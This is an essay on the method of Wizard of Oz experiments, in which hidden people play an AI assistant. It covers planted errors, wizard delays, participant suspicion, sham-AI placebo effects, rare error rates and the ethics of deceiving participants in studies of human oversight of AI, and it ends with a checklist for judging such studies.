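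### Slow, inconsistent and hopeful wizards

Schlögl, Doherty and Luz (2014), in *Wizard of Oz Experimentation for Language Technology Applications*, interviewed 20 people who had run such studies. The most common problem, named by nine of them, was delays caused by the wizard.

A slow typist can hold back people who are dictating, but a slow adviser may make overseers look more careful than they would be with an instant assistant. Someone who waits 40 seconds for an answer can use that time to study the evidence, while someone who gets it instantly has to decide to stop and look. Long waits can also make overseers less careful, because they may become frustrated and accept an answer just to finish. Pettersson and Wik describe a study by Akers in which the wizard needed over a minute to simulate some actions, and participants became frustrated.

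Prepared answers solve most of the speed problem and also make the wizard's work less tiring. An experienced wizard told Pettersson and Wik that she could manage only about three sessions a day. If a wizard tires and makes more mistakes as a session goes on, researchers may mistake the effects for changes in how much the overseer trusts the assistant.

Wizards can differ in style even when they have the same training and written protocols, as they did in Lee, Mott and Lester's study. If a reassuring wizard serves most of the people in one group, the group may seem more trusting for that reason alone. Researchers can prevent this by assigning wizards to participants at random. They could also use a single wizard, but then the results may depend on that person's habits.

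The EAGLES checklist describes splitting the job between two people, one to find the answer and one to communicate with the participant. It suggests that this might improve consistency without slowing the replies, but that experiments still need to confirm it. Recordings remove more of the variation, as in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, where the confederate only had to play the right message at the right time.

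A wizard who knows the hypothesis can also unintentionally push the results towards what the researchers expect. For example, a wizard who expects untrained overseers to miss an error may defend it more confidently to them than to trained ones. Khadpe's travel agents avoided this problem because they did not know how the researchers had described the chatbot to each customer. Wizards who defend planted errors may have to know which answers are wrong, but they don't need to know which group the overseer is in.

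### Mistakes a machine would not make

Suppose a wizard gives 100 answers, of which five contain planted errors and three contain accidental ones. An overseer rejects the three accidental errors and accepts all 92 correct answers. Researchers who know only about the planted errors would count three unjustified rejections out of 95 answers they believe are correct, and report underreliance of about 3% when the true rate is zero.

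To prevent this, an expert who did not play the wizard can mark every answer from a recording. *Design by simulation* recommends setting a limit on the wizard's errors and discarding any dialogue that exceeds it. This is sensible for collecting examples of how people speak, but risky in a study of oversight. Wizards probably make most of their mistakes when overseers ask difficult questions, so discarding those sessions may exclude the most careful overseers.

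People also make different kinds of mistakes from machines. A person playing the AI in a hurry misspells words or forgets an earlier reply, but a language model's errors can appear in fluent text with no such signs of carelessness. The study will make oversight seem easier than it is if overseers catch the person's errors because they look careless, or if human debaters lie badly.

When researchers know what errors they want, software can help produce them. *Design by simulation* suggests letting a fast typist transcribe speech correctly while a program adds recognition errors at the chosen rate. Researchers could similarly take errors from the records of real models and insert them into an expert's answers. They can only guess what errors a future model will make, so it is safer to test several kinds. They should also report the results for each kind, because an average over easy and hard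 errors mostly reflects how many of each they chose to include.

### Participants who suspect a person

In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), eight student workers played customer-service chatbots for 179 people. Only 44.1% of participants did not know they were talking to a person, while 21.2% strongly suspected it and 5.0% were certain. The students wrote their own replies and recruited participants from their social circles, so some participants may have recognised a friend's way of writing.

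That experiment took place before ChatGPT came out. People now expect a chatbot to write fluently, so they are less likely than before to detect a wizard from natural language and more likely to detect one from slow typing.

Scripted studies give participants fewer clues to the deception. In *A funny companion* (2025), participants read jokes that supposedly came from either an AI or a person, and 63 of them later named the source the researchers had intended. But the researchers had asked them to recall who told the jokes, and someone can remember a cover story without fully believing it.

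Schecter, Hohenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Vero*, provide ready-made materials for simulating an AI teammate in a video call, including animations, an introductory video and training for the person playing the AI. They report that participants found the simulated teammate highly believable. Other researchers can use the same materials to check whether the deception works on different people.

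If participants suspect that a person is behind the assistant, their oversight could become weaker or stronger. They may forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's, as some Dundee participants perhaps did, or they may question a person more freely. The effect is more predictable when participants suspect that the researchers have planted errors, because they will look for them. Questions about the hidden operator do not detect this second suspicion, because a participant may be sure that the assistant is real and still guess that the study is testing their vigilance.

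Researchers should therefore ask about both before they reveal anything. They can begin with an open question, such as what the participant thought the study was about. *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (2026) asked people directly whether they felt a human could be controlling any of the systems. A direct question like this should come last, because it may suggest the idea to participants.

Excluding everyone who was suspicious can also distort the result. Suppose 30 of 100 participants are suspicious and catch 70% of the errors, while the other 70 catch 40%. The average is 49%, but it falls to 40% if the researchers exclude the suspicious group. If those 30 people are watchful by nature, they would be watchful at work too, so 40% is too low. If suspicion made them watchful, 49% is too high. Researchers usually can't tell which is true, so they should report both figures.

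### Expectations created by the label "AI"

Participants who believe the cover story have expectations about the AI. Several experiments have isolated the effect of these expectations by using a sham AI that does nothing, like a placebo in a drug trial.

In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) had people rearrange letters into words. In their second experiment, 75 participants attempted 40 puzzles with no help and 40 while an AI supposedly watched them through a webcam and adjusted the difficulty to their stress. The difficulty never changed. People expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it. They solved about 61% in both conditions, but afterwards still thought they had done better with the AI.

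The effect depended on the story and on whether people could compare conditions. In the first experiment, where each person experienced only one condition, the webcam story did not significantly raise expectations. A simpler story, in which the AI adjusted the difficulty to people's errors, raised both their expectations and their later ratings.

In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same* (2023), Kloft, Welsch and colleagues tried to give some participants low expectations of an AI. The 64 participants identified letters that flashed on a screen. About half read that the AI had improved other users' performance, and the rest read that it had worsened performance and increased stress. Both groups expected to do better with the AI.

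They also did very slightly better with the sham AI switched on, responding in 604 milliseconds on average and getting 90.1% right, compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.4% with it off. Practice made a bigger difference to their speed, since they were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment than in the first.

Only 27 of the 64 participants said they had fully believed in the AI. Another 27 reported some suspicion, and ten said they had not believed in it. The speed advantage did not depend on these answers, which is odd if belief in the AI caused it. But Kloft and colleagues asked about belief after revealing the deception, when some people may have preferred to say they had not been fooled.

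The newest of these experiments, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse that supposedly had AI support, and staged a small setup error to make the story more convincing. The students expected to do better with the supposed AI, but they did not point faster or more accurately, and afterwards they rated the mouse's usability and their own workload about the same as without it.

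The label therefore seems to raise expectations fairly reliably, but to raise ratings only sometimes and barely improve performance. A wizard study that relies on participants' reports that the assistant helped them may be measuring their expectations. Kosch and colleagues recommend comparing a new system with a sham version. Participants would notice if a sham adviser gave no advice, but researchers can give the same advice under a different label. Von Felten and colleagues cite an experiment in which Leffrang and Mueller called a standard statistical model "AI". This changed what people thought of the model, but not how far they followed its advice.

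None of the three sham-AI experiments gave people wrong advice, so they can't show whether the AI label increases overreliance. Real assistants carry the label too, so removing it would make a study less realistic. The greater danger is a cover story that makes the assistant sound more capable than a real product's description would.

Warnings may only partly correct expectations. In an online follow-up with 90 people, Kloft and colleagues made one group answer questions about the negative description correctly before continuing. This group no longer expected to get more letters right with the AI, but still expected to be faster.

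### Errors too rare to wait for

Suppose an assistant gives one wrong answer in 1,000, and its errors are independent. The chance of seeing at least one error in *n* answers is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

For this to reach 95%, 0.999ⁿ must fall to 0.05, so

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.

Researchers would therefore need about 3,000 answers to be reasonably sure of seeing one natural error. At a minute per answer, that takes 50 hours, and they would learn very little from one error about how often people miss them. To collect 60 errors, they would need about 60,000 answers.

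Sharing the work among many participants does not solve the problem, because no participant sees hundreds of correct answers in a row, which is what makes a reliable assistant hard to supervise. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong and 100 people check 30 answers each, about three of them will see an error, and none of those three will have seen more than 29 correct answers first.

Researchers usually plant errors at a much higher rate than a reliable AI would make them. In Dratsch's study, radiologists saw 12 wrong suggestions in 50, a rate 240 times that of an assistant that errs once in 1,000. People who keep finding errors have a reason to keep looking for them. In Dissanayake's programming study, participants caught hidden errors more often right after a visible failure than after a task with correct code, although the group that had just seen correct code was tiny. Studies with many planted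 errors therefore probably underestimate how often people would miss rare ones.

The error rate also changes what a warning sign means. Suppose an overseer notices something odd in 80% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. If 10% of the answers are wrong, the chance that an odd-looking answer really is wrong is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 82%.

If only one answer in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is

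(0.001 × 0.80) / (0.001 × 0.80 + 0.999 × 0.02) ≈ 4%.

With the better assistant, the overseer would investigate about 25 odd-looking answers for every error they found. They might reasonably stop investigating for that reason, even if they were as alert as ever. A study with a 10% error rate would never give them that reason to stop.

A higher miss rate does not necessarily mean more harm. If overseers miss half the errors of an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time, 50 wrong answers in every 1,000 get through. If they miss 90% of the errors of an assistant that is wrong once in 1,000 answers, fewer than one in every 1,000 gets through. The second assistant is much safer unless its rare errors are far more damaging.

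Researchers can keep errors rare by planting only one per person, near the end of a long session, as the Volvo experiments did. They could also show different groups answers with error rates of 20%, 10%, 5% and 2%. If people miss a larger share of errors as the rate falls, they probably miss an even larger share at 0.1%, although the trend can't show exactly how large. The reliance drills that Hunter and colleagues propose would come closest to real conditions, because an organisation could hide a few planted errors among thousands of ordinary answers.

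### Short sessions and low stakes

An hour with an assistant may be too short for people to develop the habits they would have at work. Pettersson and Wik criticise a study of children and a robot because its interactions lasted only two minutes. Readers also cannot always tell how long interactions lasted. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (2023) examined 325 studies and found shortcomings in how they reported this and other basic details.

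A short study can mislead because its participants are new to the assistant. They haven't yet learned where it is weak, so they may trust it too much. They also haven't got used to its good answers, so they may check it more than they will later. Excess trust may matter more when the assistant is often wrong. A nearly perfect assistant has few weaknesses to discover, so a short study of one probably makes people look more careful than they would be after longer use.

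Low stakes give participants less reason to check a report, since they lose nothing by approving a bad one. But participants also know that researchers are watching, and people behave more carefully when they are observed, even if they don't have to think aloud.

Pettersson and Wik describe a study by Eklund of real customers' calls to a telephone company, in which hidden humans controlled the replies. The callers said things like "er" and "ah" about twice as often as people in laboratory studies. Eklund suggested that people speak more fluently when they know someone is recording them. If so, they may well also check an assistant's work more thoroughly when they know researchers are watching.

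Paying people for catching errors would give them more reason to care about accuracy, but it could make them check far more than an employee with other work to do. It would be better to also pay them for the amount of work they finish, so that checking takes time away from other paid work. Scientists who use an assistant on their own data already have a reason to care about the result, but researchers then have no answer key.

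### Trusting the researchers instead of the machine

Someone who follows bad advice in an experiment may be trusting the people who run it, and if so, the study will exaggerate how much participants trust the machine. The volunteers who followed a robot through smoke may have assumed that no university would lead them into danger, and Volvo's employees had a colleague in the back seat. In the sham-AI experiments, participants had little evidence beyond the researchers' word that the AI existed.

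Some of this trust also exists outside experiments. An employee whose company supplies an assistant may assume, as a participant does, that someone has tested it. The problem is participants' additional belief that nothing bad can happen because they are in an experiment.

Researchers can look for that belief by asking participants, before the debriefing, what they thought would happen if they followed wrong advice. They could also tell some participants that the laboratory running the study built the assistant, and tell others that an outside company did. A large difference in how much the two groups trusted the assistant would suggest that trust depends on who people think built it.

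### Deceiving participants

People cannot fully consent to a study when the researchers have misled them about what it involves. The usual remedy is to reveal the deception afterwards and let participants decide what happens to their data. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, participants learned at the end that a person had written the replies and that the researchers were studying their emotions. They then had seven days to withdraw. Kloft and colleagues asked participants to consent again, and in *Users and Wizards in Conversations* participants could meet the person who had played the system.

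Researchers can sometimes avoid telling a direct lie. In *Effects of system voice quality on user utterances in speech dialogue systems*, Fraser and Gilbert (1991) didn't tell participants what was behind a simulated flight-information service, and the participants concluded that it was a computer. The study still depended on that false belief, so a debriefing was as necessary as it would have been after a direct lie. Researchers can also say in advance that they will withhold some information until the end. This is more honest, but it may make people suspicious.

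Using a hidden person also raises privacy concerns, because people may tell a machine things they would not tell a stranger. Pettersson and Wik worry particularly about live websites, where the wizard might recognise a user. They also warn that a wizard who seems too human could give a child a lasting false idea of what computers understand. Adults who work with a simulated expert assistant could likewise become too confident in real ones.

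In studies of oversight, many participants learn in the debriefing that they missed an error. A doctor or pilot may find this upsetting or worry about their job. Researchers should explain that they designed the errors to be hard to catch, and should not share individual results with employers, especially when the employer is running the study.

The deception can be hard on the wizards too. In the customer-service study, they had to steer some conversations towards an unhappy ending, and could use irony or refuse to cooperate. Robot researchers have noticed that wizards can find it distressing to deceive or argue with participants, but ethics committees generally consider only the risks to participants. Spending all day defending false answers to people who are trying to get things right is similarly unpleasant. Prepared replies, shorter shifts and the freedom to stop would help.

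None of this would be necessary if the wizard didn't need to hide. *Questioning Wizard of Oz* (Nasir, Oppliger and Bruno, 2022) tested whether hiding is needed, using 29 adults. Each teamed up with a robot to play Connect 4 against a computer, then had a conversation with the robot. The robot's words revealed the operator to one group. A second group heard a lie about the operator, and a third heard nothing about the operator.

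The groups did not differ significantly in how they perceived the robot, and telling people about the operator did not seem to change whether they thought the robot was autonomous. Nasir and colleagues suggest that hiding the operator may be unnecessary in some contexts. But with only about ten people in each group, they could easily have missed a real difference. The groups did differ significantly in how willing they were to follow the robot's suggestions, which is what studies of reliance measure.

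The case for hiding the wizard therefore depends on the research question. In a debate between experts, the judge can know that the debaters are people, because the researchers mainly want to know whether a less informed person can find the truth. Researchers studying how readily people trust a machine have a stronger reason to hide the wizard, at least until a trial with many more than 29 people shows that knowing about the wizard doesn't change how many errors participants catch.

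### A checklist for judging a study

| Question | Likely problem if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did an independent expert check the wizard's answers? | Justified rejections count as underreliance |
| Were the wizards unaware of which group each participant was in? | Results lean towards the hypothesis |
| Did replies arrive as fast as a real assistant's would? | People have extra time to check and look too careful |
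| Were the errors like those of a capable machine? | Oversight looks too easy if the errors look careless |
| Did researchers ask about suspicion before the debriefing? | Nobody knows what participants thought they were judging |
| Does the conclusion rest on what people did, not only on their ratings? | The assistant looks too helpful |
| Were errors rare, or did the study compare several error rates? | People look too alert |
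| Did participants have time to get used to the assistant? | People look too careful if it rarely fails |
| Did both mistakes and checking cost participants something? | Checking could be too high or too low |
| Did researchers separate trust in the machine from trust in themselves? | People seem to trust the machine too much |
| Could participants withdraw their data after learning the truth? | The study used people in a way they had not agreed to |
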